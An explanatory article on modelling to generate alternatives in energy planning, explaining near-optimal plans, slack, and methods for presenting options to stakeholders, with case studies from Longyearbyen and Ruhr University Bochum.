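# Presenting diverse near-optimal alternatives to decision-makers and stakeholders

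## What near-optimal alternatives are and why people are asked to choose

An optimisation model is a mathematical description of a decision. It has variables for the things a planner can set, such as how much wind power to build, and constraints that any workable plan must meet, such as enough electricity in every hour. It also has an objective, usually total cost, which a computer program minimises. A plan that meets all the constraints is feasible, and the cheapest feasible plan is the optimum. Governments and grid operators use these models to plan energy systems, and planners were already using them for wastewater treatment and land use in the 1970s.

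Near-optimal alternatives are feasible plans that cost only slightly more than the cheapest one. There may be many of them, and some are very different from the cheapest plan. The usual practice is to report only the optimum, but for several decades some researchers have argued that planners, officials and the public should see a varied selection of near-optimal plans and make the choice themselves.

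### From one optimum to a set of plans

Most large planning models are linear, which means that costs and effects grow in proportion to quantities. Hajikazemi and Steinke (2026), in *G-ORACLE*, a paper on search methods for energy models, write the basic problem as:

minimise c·x, subject to Ax ≤ b

Here x lists all the decisions, c holds the cost of one unit of each, and A and b together express the constraints. Call the lowest achievable cost C*. The near-optimal set is then every x for which:

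Ax ≤ b and c·x ≤ (1 + ε) C*

The slack, ε, is the margin above the optimal cost that the analyst chooses to accept. A slack of 10% allows plans costing up to 1.1 times the optimum. Energy studies tend to use a slack between 2% and 20%. In *Near-optimal energy planning strategies with modeling to generate alternatives*, Lombardi, van Greevenbroek and colleagues (2025) concede that the evidence behind that range is narrow and call for more research on what people are willing to pay.

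A small example shows how much the amount of slack can matter. Suppose a town needs 100 units of electricity and can get them only from wind, at 1.00 per unit, or solar, at 1.02. Total cost is 100 plus 0.02 for each unit of solar, so the optimum is all wind, at 100. Allowing 2% slack raises the budget to 102. The most expensive mix, all solar, costs exactly that, so every mix qualifies. With 1% slack, solar could supply at most 50 units, and with 0.5%, at most 25.

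Two variables are easy to explore by hand, but a real model may have millions, so analysts have to search the near-optimal set for plans worth looking at. The methods for this search are called modelling to generate alternatives, or MGA. They started with Downey Brill, an engineer at the University of Illinois. Brill (1979), in *The Use of Optimization Models in Public-Sector Planning*, objected to expecting "the answer" from a model and wanted models to produce alternatives that would make people think. Brill, Chang and Hopkins (1982), in *Modeling to Generate Alternatives*, demonstrated his method, Hop, Skip, and Jump, on a land use problem from a regional planning commission.

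Chang, Brill and Hopkins (1981), in *Methods for Generating Alternative Solutions to Water Resources Planning Problems*, describe a way to generate alternative plans. The analyst first solves the model for the lowest cost, then adds a constraint that total cost may not exceed this optimum plus an acceptable margin. Instead of cost, the analyst now minimises the sum of all the variables that were above zero in the first plan. The new plan avoids whatever the first one relied on, as far as the budget and the other constraints allow. For the third plan, the sum covers every variable used in either of the first two. The analyst continues until no new plan appears or there are enough different ones to look at.

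In the wind and solar example, the first plan uses only wind, so the second run minimises wind and produces an all-solar plan costing 102. A third run would minimise wind plus solar, but these always add up to 100, so it would not favour any mix over another. Averaging the two plans gives the mixes in between, because in a linear model any weighted average of two near-optimal plans is also feasible and within the budget. In *Modelling to Generate Continuous Alternatives*, Lau, Wang and colleagues (2024) use this property to produce new plans from existing ones in seconds, fast enough for people to try out requests during a meeting.

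Later MGA methods keep the cost constraint but change how the objective is set. Some push each technology to its minimum and then its maximum, while others draw the weights at random. Hajikazemi and Steinke point out that these rules of thumb provide no measure of how much of the near-optimal set is still unexplored. Their method encloses the set between an inner and an outer boundary and stops once the two are within a chosen distance of each other. Knowing how much is unexplored matters to the person choosing, because a plan missing from the options shown may be too expensive, or the search may never have reached it.

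*Using modeling to generate alternatives (MGA) to expand our thinking* (DeCarolis, 2011) brought the approach into energy modelling, where most of the recent work has taken place. Energy models behave rather like the toy example. Lombardi and colleagues compared six studies of European countries, the western United States and Europe as a whole. With only 2% slack, wind capacity could shift by as much as 47%, and solar by as much as 68%, of the total renewable capacity in the cheapest plan. Modellers call an optimum flat when plans this different cost nearly the same.

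### Two arguments for handing the choice to people

One argument for presenting alternatives is that a model leaves out some objectives, meaning things people care about that the optimisation does not measure. In energy planning, Lombardi and colleagues mention opposition to changes in the landscape, the distribution of economic gains and losses, and shortages of labour or materials that limit how fast anyone can build. An analyst can turn some of these unmodelled objectives into constraints, but a constraint sets an exact limit, and the real limit is usually imprecise. Brill, Chang and Hopkins took a broader view, in which the missing issues might be qualitative, unknown, or known to the decision-makers but "unrevealed" by them. For example, a mayor may be sure that one district will never accept a waste plant but prefer not to see this in a planning document. More modelling won't uncover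 that objection, but a mayor who sees six plans can reject the two that put the plant there.

Some historical evidence suggests that real decisions depart from the cheapest option. Trutnevyte (2016), in *Does cost optimization approximate the real-world energy transition?*, modelled the British electricity system from 1990 to 2014 with hindsight and found that its actual development had cost 9–23% more than the optimum, depending on the assumptions. Lombardi and colleagues take this as a sign that decision-makers pay extra for features they value. That could plausibly explain part of the gap, but mistakes, delays and bad forecasts also make a system more expensive than a plan drawn up afterwards. The figure therefore gives a rough idea of how much extra cost societies tolerate, but it is weaker evidence that they got something they wanted for the money.

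The other argument is that future costs are uncertain. Planning models cover decades, and nobody knows the price of solar panels in 2045 to within 2%. If solar in the example turned out to cost 0.99 instead of 1.02, the optimum would change from all wind to all solar. A ranking that such a small error can reverse is a poor reason to discard every plan but one.

I̶t is easy to take this too far, though.

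The three plans are within 2% of each other on the central estimate, but their actual costs could differ by more, and uncertainty about prices makes it hard to know which will prove expensive. Suppose wind costs 1.00 and solar could cost anywhere from 0.92 to 1.12. If solar costs 0.92, the all-wind town pays 8.7% more than it needed to. If solar costs 1.12, the all-solar town overpays by 12%. A town with about 42 units of solar overpays by roughly 5% at worst, which makes its plan much the safest of the three.

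*Exploring Low-Regret Energy System Transition Pathways with Modeling to Generate Alternatives* (Schricker, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in a model of an industrial energy system in Germany with uncertain prices for energy and carbon permits. Plans that were optimal for one price scenario could cost up to 30.9% more than necessary in another, while the most cautious plan never cost more than 2.2% extra. The paper therefore counts a plan as near-optimal only if its cost stays within a set margin of the optimum for each scenario. This stricter test still leaves plenty of choice. With a margin of 3.5%, the ranges open to the planner were on average about 60% as wide as with 10%. However, a large share of that width came from surplus equipment that was hardly ever run, so a wide range can overstate the number of sensible plans.

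Doubtful cost estimates are a reason to distrust the ranking of plans, but analysts have mathematical methods for dealing with uncertain prices, and Lombardi and colleagues recommend them for that purpose. The main reason to ask people is that the model leaves out some objectives, and people have the missing information about them.

### Why more objectives in the model are not enough

Missing objectives can be added through multi-objective optimisation, which takes two or more measured goals and computes the Pareto frontier, the set of plans in which no goal can improve without another getting worse. People then choose a plan from this set.

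This works when the goals are few and clear, and Lombardi and colleagues accept that it may then be the better tool. They consider it poorly suited to problems with more than two or three objectives, or with goals that are still vague at the start. Chang and colleagues had already listed the practical problems in 1981: some goals are hard to measure, the computation becomes impractical as the number of objectives grows, and many plans along the frontier are nearly identical.

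Their deeper objection, which goes back to Brill's 1979 paper, is that the best plan may not lie on the frontier. Suppose wind is cheaper than solar and takes up less land, and the analyst optimises for both cost and land. An all-wind plan then wins on both counts, and the frontier shrinks to that single plan. If residents dislike the sight of turbines and would prefer a half-and-half mix, the method discards their plan because it is worse on both measured goals. Adding visual impact as a third objective would fix this case if someone knew about the complaint beforehand and could quantify it, but the analysis would usually still omit some other concern.

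MGA keeps such plans under consideration, but the analyst must still set the slack and decide which variables count as a difference between plans. Bergup, Finke and colleagues (2026), in *Value-focused modelling to generate alternatives*, note that analysts generally make these decisions without consulting the people affected, so the resulting plans may match those people's interests only by accident. For example, a search that varies the total amount of wind power will be of little use to residents who object to where the turbines stand.

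### Five levels of use

Lombardi and colleagues arrange the possible uses of MGA in five levels, inspired by Sherry Arnstein's 1969 ladder of citizen participation. At the lowest level, a study that reports a single optimum should only state that near-optimal alternatives may exist. At level two, the analyst tests particular claims. If a study concludes that wind is indispensable, the analyst can check this with one extra run that minimises wind within the budget. In the toy example, that run reduces wind to zero, which shows that the claim is false.

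Level three shows flexibility more broadly, such as which technologies can replace each other and the minimum investment that every plan includes. Level four maps the whole near-optimal set for a few important variables. A common mistake in reading such a map is to assume that, because onshore wind and offshore wind can each fall to zero, both can do so in the same plan.

Policymakers, industry and citizens take part only at level five, first by steering the search towards the plans that interest them and then by working towards one they can agree on. This level has also been tried the least. Lombardi and colleagues write that the methods now need systematic evaluation in more, and more varied, field trials. *Exploring near-optimal energy systems with stakeholders* (Vågerö, van Greevenbroek and colleagues, 2025) observes that researchers have rarely shown MGA alternatives to real stakeholders,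 although an interactive version for an airline scheduling problem existed as early as 1990.

### Four ways of choosing

People can choose among near-optimal plans in several quite different ways, the simplest of which is picking from a list. An MGA run typically yields hundreds of plans, far more than anyone can compare, so an analyst shortens the list, often to the few plans that differ most from one another. The people choosing see complete plans and need no special training, but the analyst has already made much of the decision by shortening the list.

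Sliders let people set the amount of each technology themselves instead of choosing from a short list. The program keeps the combination feasible and within the budget. Vågerö and colleagues used such a tool to have residents of the Arctic town of Longyearbyen design an energy system. Moving one slider changes the range left on the others. In the toy example, setting wind to 30 fixes solar at 70. Metrics beside the sliders, such as emissions or land use, show the consequences.

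In value elicitation, an interviewer asks people what they care about and how they would trade one goal against another. A formula then scores every plan from their answers, so people do not pick a plan themselves. Bergup and colleagues used this method, called multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA), to rank 691 energy plans for a German university campus on behalf of eleven stakeholders. MCDA works with large numbers of plans, but it depends on stated preferences (what people say they want), while lists and sliders bring out revealed preferences (what their choices imply). Lau and colleagues caution that the two do not always agree and that either may change when people learn something new.

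In the remaining procedure, an AI selects a restricted group of actions, called an action set, and the person must choose one of them, as players do in the wildfire game in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025). The AI selects the actions by estimating how good each one is, so an error in its estimates can remove the best action before the person sees it.

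## Longyearbyen: residents design an Arctic energy system

Longyearbyen is the main settlement on Svalbard, a Norwegian archipelago at 78 degrees north. The town has about 2,500 residents and no connection to a larger power grid, so it depends on local energy sources and on fuel that arrives by ship. For decades it burned local coal. Edvardsen (2026), in *Chair of the Longyearbyen Local Council*, reports that the coal plant closed in autumn 2023 and that the town has used diesel for electricity and heat since then.

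In March 2024, a few months after the switch, Vågerö and colleagues asked residents to design an energy system for the town. They approached people in public places and recruited 126, about 5% of the population. Sessions lasted 5 to 20 minutes. The paper first appeared in 2025 and was revised in April 2026.

Participants used an interactive screen with five sliders, each controlling one kind of investment. Seven metrics beside the sliders, including emissions, vulnerability and the prices of electricity and heat, changed as the sliders moved. The researchers had computed 56,050 designs beforehand, so the program did not have to solve the full model while participants waited. They also allowed a slack of up to 125%, where energy studies normally allow at most 20%, so residents could choose a system costing up to 2.25 times the optimum.

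### How the sliders keep every design feasible

A full energy model contains far more than five variables. It has to decide, for example, how much each plant produces and how much energy goes into storage in every hour. A resident can't set all of these, so the researchers projected the near-optimal set onto the five investments. A combination of slider settings belongs to the projection if at least one complete plan exists that has those investments, meets every constraint and stays within the budget. In symbols, with y for the five slider settings:

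P = { y : some x has these five investments, with Ax ≤ b and c·x ≤ (1 + ε) C* }

An invented town with three energy sources shows what the projection does. The town needs 100 units of energy, and it can use wind at 1 per unit, solar at 2 or imported fuel at 3. The optimum is all wind, at a cost of 100. A slack of 125% raises the budget to 225. Suppose the screen has sliders only for solar (s) and fuel (f), and wind supplies the remaining 100 − s − f units. The total cost is then:

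(100 − s − f) + 2s + 3f = 100 + s + 2f

A pair of settings is allowed if neither is negative, s + f is at most 100 and s + 2f is at most 125. Wind no longer appears in these conditions, but each pair that satisfies them works with at least one amount of wind.

The program also has to update each slider's limits whenever another slider moves. With solar at zero, fuel can go up to 62.5. If a resident sets solar to 40, the limit on fuel drops to 42.5, because the solar panels have used up part of the budget. With solar at 90, fuel can go no higher than 10, because the town needs only 10 more units. The slider stops in the same way in both cases, so a resident may not realise that one limit comes from the budget and the other from how much energy the town needs.

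The order in which people move the sliders can matter too. Someone who starts with solar can choose from its full range, but then has a smaller range left for fuel. They can go back and lower solar, but many people may not bother in a session of a few minutes.

The exact outline of the projection is difficult to compute for a large model. However, any weighted average of the precomputed designs is also feasible, so a program that keeps the sliders within the region spanned by those designs will never show an impossible system. It may exclude some possible systems near the edge.

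Most slider settings fall between computed designs, so the program estimates their metrics by interpolation, averaging the values of nearby designs. In the invented town, suppose the computer has solved one design with 100 units of solar and no fuel, and another with 50 units of fuel and 50 of wind. Both cost 200. A resident's choice of 50 solar and 25 fuel is halfway between them. The program can correctly report a cost of 200 and half the second design's fuel emissions.

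Interpolation is exact here because cost and emissions add up, but it works less well for metrics that don't. For example, reliance on a single technology could be scored by squaring each technology's share and adding the results. An all-wind system and an all-solar system would each score 1, and an even mix of the two would score 0.5, but interpolating between the two extremes would give the mix a 1. Computing many designs reduces this error by bringing neighbouring designs closer together. Even 56,050 designs are fairly sparse in five dimensions, though, equivalent to a regular grid with only about nine settings per slider.

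Two complete plans can have the same five investments but operate differently. For example, one might burn more fuel and the other rely more on storage. The screen can show only one set of metrics for each slider position, so someone has to decide which plan those metrics describe.

### How the vulnerability score depends on its weights

Emissions and prices are familiar quantities, but vulnerability has no natural unit. Vågerö and colleagues had to construct a score for it, and they gave dependence on imports a weight of 50%. With D for import dependence and R for the rest of the score, the formula has this form:

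V = 0.5 × D + 0.5 × R

Two invented designs illustrate D and R, which both run from 0 (safe) to 1 (vulnerable). A diesel system depends heavily on imports but does well on everything else, so D is 0.8 and R is 0.2. A system of wind, solar and storage needs little imported fuel but does worse on the rest, so D is 0.2 and R is 0.7.

| Weight on imports | Diesel system | Wind, solar and storage |
|---|---|---|
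| 50% | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 30% | 0.38 | 0.55 |

The renewable system looks slightly less vulnerable with the 50% weight but much more vulnerable with 30%, and the ranking changes at about 45%. A resident who used the score to pick the safest system would therefore choose differently depending on a weight that the researchers had set before the session.

The weight they chose is easy to defend. In 2026, after the war in Iran pushed up oil prices, High North News' *Svalbard* reported that companies in Longyearbyen were affected because the town's heat and power come from diesel. But Nordic Energy Research's *Building resilient energy systems in the Arctic* describes a place where bad weather can quickly make a loss of heating dangerous, and where it is hard to recruit and keep the specialists that a more complex system would need. Someone who has lived through an Arctic winter might reasonably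 put more weight on simple equipment than on independence from shipping.

Residents can use the sliders to change much of the design, but not how the metrics are defined. An interface could let them set the weights themselves, or show import dependence as a separate number and let them judge its importance. Either would make the screen more complicated, which is a drawback in a session that may last only five minutes.

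### What residents chose

Nearly all the interest of the results lies in the difference between the cost of the designs and the extra cost that people said they would accept:

| Cost above the optimum | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Designs people chose | 81% | 91% |
| Extra cost people said they would accept | 26% | 15% |

Most of the designs that residents made exceeded the median resident's stated limit. The mean stated limit is above the median, which suggests that most people gave modest figures and a few gave very high ones. The mean cost of the chosen designs is below the median, so the typical design was expensive and a smaller number of cheap ones brought the average down.

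In 2024, Longyearbyen lokalstyre, the local council, budgeted NOK 284 million for the town's energy supply. This is the cost of the existing diesel system, not the model's optimum, so it gives only a rough idea of the sums involved. An extra 15% would be about NOK 43 million a year, or NOK 17,000 per resident. An extra 91% would be NOK 258 million, or about NOK 103,000 per resident, although businesses and public institutions would pay part of it.

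Participants also named what they had prioritised, including low emissions, low vulnerability and a low electricity price. They generally achieved their priorities, except on the price of heat. The five investments may have given them too little control over that price, or they may have accepted a higher one in exchange for something else they wanted.

The match between residents' stated priorities and their designs is good evidence that they understood the sliders and did not move them at random. The evidence is slightly weaker because residents could have named their priorities after noticing which numbers turned out well. A resident could also use the tool competently to reduce emissions and still have little sense of what the reduction costs.

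### Why the designs cost so much more than people said they would pay

The residents' choices may reflect their real preferences. They may have stated a modest limit in the abstract, then discovered when they saw the metrics that lower emissions or less dependence on imports was worth far more to them. Advocates of interactive tools hope for this kind of learning. But there are at least four other explanations, and the study had no comparison group that could distinguish between them.

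**The slack limit was very wide.** If a person in the invented town set the two sliders at random, with every allowed combination equally likely, the resulting design would cost about 80% more than the optimum on average. The match with the Longyearbyen figure is a coincidence, since the prices are made up, but the reason for the high number is general. There are many more expensive designs than cheap ones, because a larger budget leaves more room to vary everything. If the same town allowed only 10% slack, random choices would average about 7% above the optimum, even though they would ignore cost just as much.

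The residents were not choosing at random, as their success with their own priorities shows. But people who care about emissions and think little about cost will also choose more expensive designs when the cost limit is high. The 81% figure can therefore be read as a willingness to pay only if a tighter limit would have produced a similar figure. Researchers could check this by giving one group a limit of 125% and another a limit of 30%.

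**Costs may have been hard to grasp.** Most people can say whether they would accept a 15% higher bill, but it is much harder to judge the cost of a whole energy system while adjusting five sliders and following seven metrics, especially for someone who has never seen the town's energy budget. This would explain why the stated and chosen figures differ, and it is consistent with the sessions being short. A simple test would be to show the extra cost in kroner per household. If residents then chose much cheaper designs, the original display had failed to convey the cost.

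**All 126 participants began from the same arbitrary design.** People often adjust too little from their starting point, an effect called anchoring that researchers have tested directly in other experiments. For example, if the starting design cost 120% more than the optimum and a resident who wanted one costing 15% more stopped halfway, the final design would cost 67.5% more than the optimum. Because the starting point never varied, the results can't be used to estimate how much it influenced participants' final designs. Starting half of them from a cheap design and half from an expensive one would have made this possible with almost no extra effort.

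**Residents do not pay the full cost of their energy.** The council's 2024 budget included NOK 125 million in state support, or 44% of the total. People would naturally be more willing to spend when the state pays for almost half. Residents may have expected the state to help, but they could not have been relying on this grant when they were interviewed. High North News reported that the government was proposing it for a revised budget due on 14 May, two months after the interviews.

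A fixed grant gives residents no reason to ignore extra costs, because energy users have to cover any increase. With a fixed grant of NOK 125 million, they would have had to cover the other NOK 159 million in 2024. If total costs rose by 81% and the grant stayed the same, their share would grow by 145%, to NOK 389 million. A price cap does give residents a reason to ignore extra costs, because households pay the same however expensive the system becomes. According to High North News' *The Norwegian Government to Strengthen Svalbard Budget With NOK 72,3 Million*, in 2026 the government proposed capping the household electricity price at NOK 1.3 per kilowatt-hour. The subsidy explanation would be more convincing if the cap had been in place in 2024.

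Subsidies also don't easily explain the gap. A person who expects the state to pay should be relaxed about cost both when answering a question and when moving a slider. The explanation works only if people took the question to be about their own bills and the sliders to be about the town's total spending. The same condition applies to explaining the gap by short stays, since many residents live in Longyearbyen for only a few years and will have left before new infrastructure is paid off.

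The wide limit and the difficulty of judging costs seem the most likely causes, since both would raise the cost of the designs without affecting what people say they would pay. The starting point could have done the same if it was expensive. The stated figures may not be accurate either, because people could say that 15% would be acceptable without having to pay it, just as they did not have to pay for their designs.

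### What the results mean for the choice of slack

Analysts who use a slack of 2% to 20% need some evidence that people would accept cost increases in that range. In the Longyearbyen study, only what residents said supports the range. The median increase they said they would accept was 15%, which is within the range, and the mean was 26%, a little above it. The designs they chose had a median increase of 91%, which does not support the range at all.

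In the invented town, a slack of 15% permits at most 15 units of solar, and a slack of 91% permits 91. An analyst who trusts the stated figure would tell residents that solar can play only a small part, while one who trusts the designs would say it can supply nearly everything.

For now, the stated figure seems the better guide, mainly because it does not depend on the limit the researchers built into the sliders. It is also closer to the 9–23% by which Britain's electricity system exceeded its optimal cost in Trutnevyte's study, although part of that excess probably came from mistakes. Still, the median answer from one small and unusual town is weak evidence for a convention that energy modellers apply to whole countries.

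### Options the sliders did not offer

Some residents asked for coal, nuclear power and lower energy demand, which the tool did not include. The request for coal is not surprising, since the coal plant had closed only about five months earlier. Going back to coal would have had a clear disadvantage, as Edvardsen reports that the town's carbon dioxide emissions fell by 45% between 2018 and 2026, partly because of the move from coal to diesel. But a resident who could see a coal system's emissions beside its price and vulnerability score might have decided against it for that reason, whereas a resident who isn't given the option learns only that someone else has ruled it out.

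The model also leaves out plans that lower demand, because it treats the amount of energy the town needs as a constraint that every design must meet in full. If the invented town cut its demand from 100 units to 90, the lowest possible cost would fall from 100 to 90, and an all-solar system would cost 180 instead of 200. Users cannot reach those plans by moving the sliders. Someone who would rather insulate houses than build turbines can only choose how to supply energy that they think the town should not be using.

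MGA is meant to help with concerns that the model leaves out, but here it could do so only if the possibilities already included a suitable plan. The requests were still useful, because the researchers learned from them what to add. They would have needed a second round to add variables for coal and nuclear power, make the level of demand adjustable, and let residents try again.

Store Norske, a state-owned company, took over the town's energy supply from the council in early 2026. According to Edvardsen, it plans to build a new diesel plant, renew the electricity and heating networks and introduce renewable energy gradually. Terje Aunevik, who chairs the local council, warns that if the work is badly planned, residents may experience the town as "a noisy construction site for the next 20 years", staffed by temporary workers with no ties to the community. The five investment sliders can describe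 the finished energy system, but not the order in which its parts are built.

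## Ruhr University Bochum: eleven stakeholders and 691 energy plans

Ruhr University Bochum, in western Germany, has 37,600 students and 6,500 employees on a single campus. In 2019 the campus used 209 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of energy. A little over half of this was heat, mostly from plants that burn natural gas. The university aims to bring its emissions to zero by 2045, the date in the state's climate law. Its energy researchers have twice used MGA to look for ways to meet that target.

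A campus suits this kind of study better than a country does because one administration runs it, real data exist, and the few people who decide about its energy supply can meet with the modellers. The more recent Bochum study involved a much smaller group than the one in Longyearbyen, where residents spent a few minutes designing a system with sliders. The Bochum participants answered questions about their values, and a formula then ranked the plans for them.

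### Energy managers help to build the model

Katharina Esser and three colleagues published the earlier study in *Applied Energy* in 2025. *Modelling to generate alternatives for the energy transition* (Finke, Esser and colleagues, 2025) describes when stakeholders took part. They met the modelling team to define the problem, then exchanged data with the team while it built and validated the model. After the team computed the cheapest plan, the two sides discussed how much slack to allow and which variables to vary in the search. They later discussed the resulting alternatives and, in a closing workshop, turned the experience into a procedure for other organisations.

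When stakeholders are involved early, an energy manager can catch a wrong assumption about a boiler before it affects every plan. Early involvement also gave the stakeholders a say in the slack, which analysts usually set alone. But the approach relied heavily on the managers responsible for campus energy, whose interests may not match those of students or other staff.

Esser's *Modelling to generate alternatives for decarbonizing the energy supply* describes a model that balances electricity, heat and cooling in all 8,760 hours of 2045 and allows no carbon dioxide emissions. The optimum was very flat, so even 1% of slack left a wide choice of heating and cooling technologies. At 10%, the campus could omit any one heating technology, and some could each supply all the heat alone.

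The team picked five plans to illustrate this freedom. Some spread the supply over many technologies, which reduces the risk if one performs poorly but means more equipment to build and maintain. Others could be linked to the university's research and teaching. The modellers chose these plans using their own ideas of what people might care about, and five plans are a tiny part of the near-optimal set.

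The full set was hard to interpret. If nearly every technology can be large, small or absent, the plans give a manager very little help in choosing a boiler. The researchers concluded that MGA needed to be combined with MCDA to find out which plans people would prefer. *Human-in-the-loop MGA to generate energy system design options matching stakeholder needs* (Lombardi and Pfenninger, 2025) proposes another approach, which is to let people name designs they like and search again from there.

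### From interviews to 691 plans

Bergup and colleagues, whose paper appeared in May 2026, began by interviewing 16 people: university managers, energy and building staff, representatives of students and employees, the state agency that owns the buildings, two utility providers, two academic energy experts and a member of a climate initiative. Interviewers asked what a future energy supply should achieve, using a list of objectives from earlier studies as a memory aid. The researchers turned the answers into eleven attributes, which are metrics that can be calculated with a formula.

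| Objective | Attributes |
|---|---|
| Economic performance | Operating and maintenance costs; investment costs; staff requirement |
| Environmental sustainability | Primary energy per unit supplied; land-use impact |
| Security of supply | Exposure to price fluctuations; diversity of energy sources |
| Feasibility | Regulatory burden; technical burden |
| Quality of campus life | Campus area; truck deliveries |

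Several people also named reliability as an important objective, but the model did not represent it, so it never became an attribute.

The researchers then used the attributes to guide the search. For each one, they looked for technologies that strongly raise it (a driver group) and technologies that contribute little to it (an avoider group). Truck deliveries, for example, come only from pellet boilers and a plant that burns biowaste, so these two are the drivers. The researchers left out the avoider group for this attribute because it would have contained every other technology and would not have helped guide the search. Diversity of sources has neither group because it depends on the whole mix. Adding a pellet boiler increases diversity in a system that uses few pellets but reduces it in one that already runs mostly on them.

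With D for the total energy or capacity of the drivers and A for that of the avoiders, each run of the search solves:

minimise p·D + q·A, subject to c·x ≤ (1 + ε) C* and the model's other constraints

The weights p and q are 1, −1 or 0. Setting p to 1 and q to 0 makes the drivers as small as the budget permits, and setting p to −1 instead makes them as large as possible. With p at −1 and q at 1, the run increases the drivers and reduces the avoiders. Each of the nine attributes that have both groups gets six runs, and truck deliveries gets two. Bergup and colleagues did these 56 runs twice, using two rules for assigning technologies to groups, which makes 112. For comparison, they did another 26 runs that maximized and minimized each of 13 technologies by itself. They did all 138 runs at each of five slack levels (1, 5, 10, 20 and 30%), which gave 690 plans, and added the cheapest plan.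 Some of the 691 plans are identical, because the two rules sometimes produced the same groups.

A driver group only roughly represents its attribute. If a group contains two technologies and one is much cheaper to expand, the search will expand that one first, even if the other affects the attribute more. Bergup and colleagues warn that this is most likely at low slack.

The attribute groups produced a wider range of outcomes than the single-technology runs on four attributes: investment costs, staff requirement, technical burden and campus area. This may not be due to the interviews, because the comparison was not quite fair. The groups for these four attributes varied how much equipment the campus would install, whereas the single-technology runs varied only how much energy each technology would produce. A search that varied the installed capacity of each technology might have found much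 of the same range without any interviews. There were also more than four times as many runs with attribute groups, and more runs tend to find a wider range. The groups also spread the plans out better between the extremes, and this advantage was more consistent than the wider range.

The stakeholders had no comparable influence on the slack. Bergup and colleagues chose the 30% limit themselves, citing Trutnevyte for the view that people generally accept extra costs up to that level. But Trutnevyte's study measured what Britain ended up spending on its electricity system, not what anyone agreed to pay.

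### Turning answers into a ranking

Twelve of the 16 people came back for a second interview. Two of them shared responsibility for the same decisions and answered jointly, so the study counts eleven stakeholders. Neither utility provider returned. The interviewers now wanted to learn how important each attribute was to each stakeholder, how much each step of improvement was worth to them, and whether strength in one attribute could make up for weakness in another.

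They weighted the attributes by swing weighting. The stakeholder imagines a plan with the worst value on every attribute and picks the one they would most like to swing to its best value. That swing gets 100 points, and the stakeholder scores the others relative to it. In an invented example, the worst plan has operating costs of €20 million a year, 1,000 truck deliveries and a large plant in the middle of campus. A stakeholder gives 100 points for cutting the costs to €12 million, 60 for removing all the trucks and 40 for removing the plant. Dividing by the total of 200 gives weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

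These weights depend on the ranges in the question. If costs varied only between €19.9 million and €20 million, even a very thrifty person should give cost little weight, since no choice of plan would save much. Asking people directly how important cost is would not account for the range.

A value function then converts each attribute to a score between 0, for the worst value, and 1, for the best. To find its shape, the interviewer looks for the value that the stakeholder considers halfway between worst and best. If a stakeholder thinks that a reduction from 1,000 trucks to 700 is worth as much as one from 700 to none, 700 trucks score 0.5, compared with 0.3 on a straight line. An exponential curve through the worst, halfway and best points gives 400 trucks a score of about 0.79. Most of the eleven stakeholders gave answers with this shape, in which improvements matter more when the starting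 point is worse. To save time, the interviewers asked only about the most important attributes under each objective and used straight lines for the others.

The remaining step combines the scores into one number. The usual formula is a weighted average, in which a high score on one attribute can fully compensate for a low score on another. The interviewers described hypothetical plans with different strengths and asked whether they were equally good overall. The stakeholders largely rejected the answers that a weighted average implies, so Bergup and colleagues used a weighted power mean:

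V = (w₁v₁^γ + w₂v₂^γ + … + wₙvₙ^γ)^(1/γ)

Each v is a score and each w is a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The exponent γ controls how far strengths can compensate for weaknesses. When it is 1, the formula is an ordinary weighted average. The researchers set it to 0.2, which makes low scores count much more heavily. With two equally weighted attributes, the results are:

| Scores on the two attributes | Weighted average | Power mean, γ = 0.2 |
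|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.50 | 0.03 |

For the second row, 0.9 to the power 0.2 is 0.979 and 0.1 to the power 0.2 is 0.631. Their average is 0.805, which gives 0.34 when raised to the fifth power. Even a perfect score on the first attribute would raise the total only to 0.36. The uneven plan's weaker score would have to rise from 0.1 to about 0.26 for its total to match the even plan's.

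The stakeholders' refusal to accept full compensation matters a great deal for MGA because the method searches for extreme plans. A plan made by pushing one group of technologies as far as the budget allows will often be excellent on some attributes and terrible on others. A weighted average could rank such a plan first for someone who would never agree to it.

Suppose one plan scores 0.9 and 0.1 and another scores 0.1 and 0.9, so that each gets 0.34 overall. A half-and-half mix of the two is also near-optimal, and if the scores change linearly, it gets 0.50. For people who dislike uneven results, some of the best plans therefore probably lie between those on the list. It would have been worth scoring such mixes as well.

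### Where the eleven agreed

Most stakeholders gave economic performance the highest weight and the quality of campus life the lowest. Beyond that they differed widely, and people from the same kind of organisation did not have similar rankings. Including someone from each organisation therefore does not guarantee that the range of opinion is represented.

The cheapest plan ranked between about 50th and 200th out of 691, depending on the stakeholder, and was in the top tenth for three of them. Bergup and colleagues see this as evidence that the plan a model would normally report does not necessarily match what people want, and that stakeholders seem willing to pay more for other benefits.

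The first conclusion is reasonable, but rankings can exaggerate the differences between plans. Each stakeholder had several plans with similarly high scores, so the plan in 50th place may be only slightly worse than the winner. The cheapest plan also scored higher than about 70% of the others for every stakeholder. The interviews don't fully support the second conclusion. The stakeholders weighed operating and investment costs as separate attributes, and the formula then scored some plans with a higher total cost more highly, but no stakeholder had to consider and accept the total cost of a particular plan.

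No plan was in the top tenth for all eleven people, but a tenth is an arbitrary and quite demanding cut-off when eleven people have to agree. The cheapest plan never ranked below about 200th, so it was in everyone's top 29%. The lowest cut-off at which some plan satisfies everyone must therefore lie between 10% and 29%. A committee would find it more useful to know that cut-off, and which plan meets it, than to know that no plan passes at 10%.

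The stakeholders agreed more about individual technologies. Every plan in every stakeholder's top tenth used a deep geothermal plant and waste heat from the university's data centre at full capacity, although across all 691 plans each ranged from absent to fully used. Both are cheap to run, perform well on the environmental attributes and are little affected by energy prices. The geothermal plant was in all of these top plans even though it is expensive to build.

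This is the most useful result in the study because it held for eleven quite different sets of weights. It is less reliable as a judgement about the technologies, because all eleven rankings used the same estimates of each technology's cost and performance. If drilling turned out to be much more expensive than estimated, the geothermal plant could lose its place in all eleven.

The stakeholders disagreed mainly about whether the rest of the heat should come from electricity or biomass. Two who worried about price fluctuations avoided air-source heat pumps and leaned towards wood pellets. One of them had no high-temperature air-source heat pumps in any top-tenth plan, and the other had them in only 10%. Two others, who put more weight on the environment and less on operating costs, accepted large numbers of them. Another stakeholder cared most about keeping investment low and favoured biomethane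 boilers, which are cheap to install.

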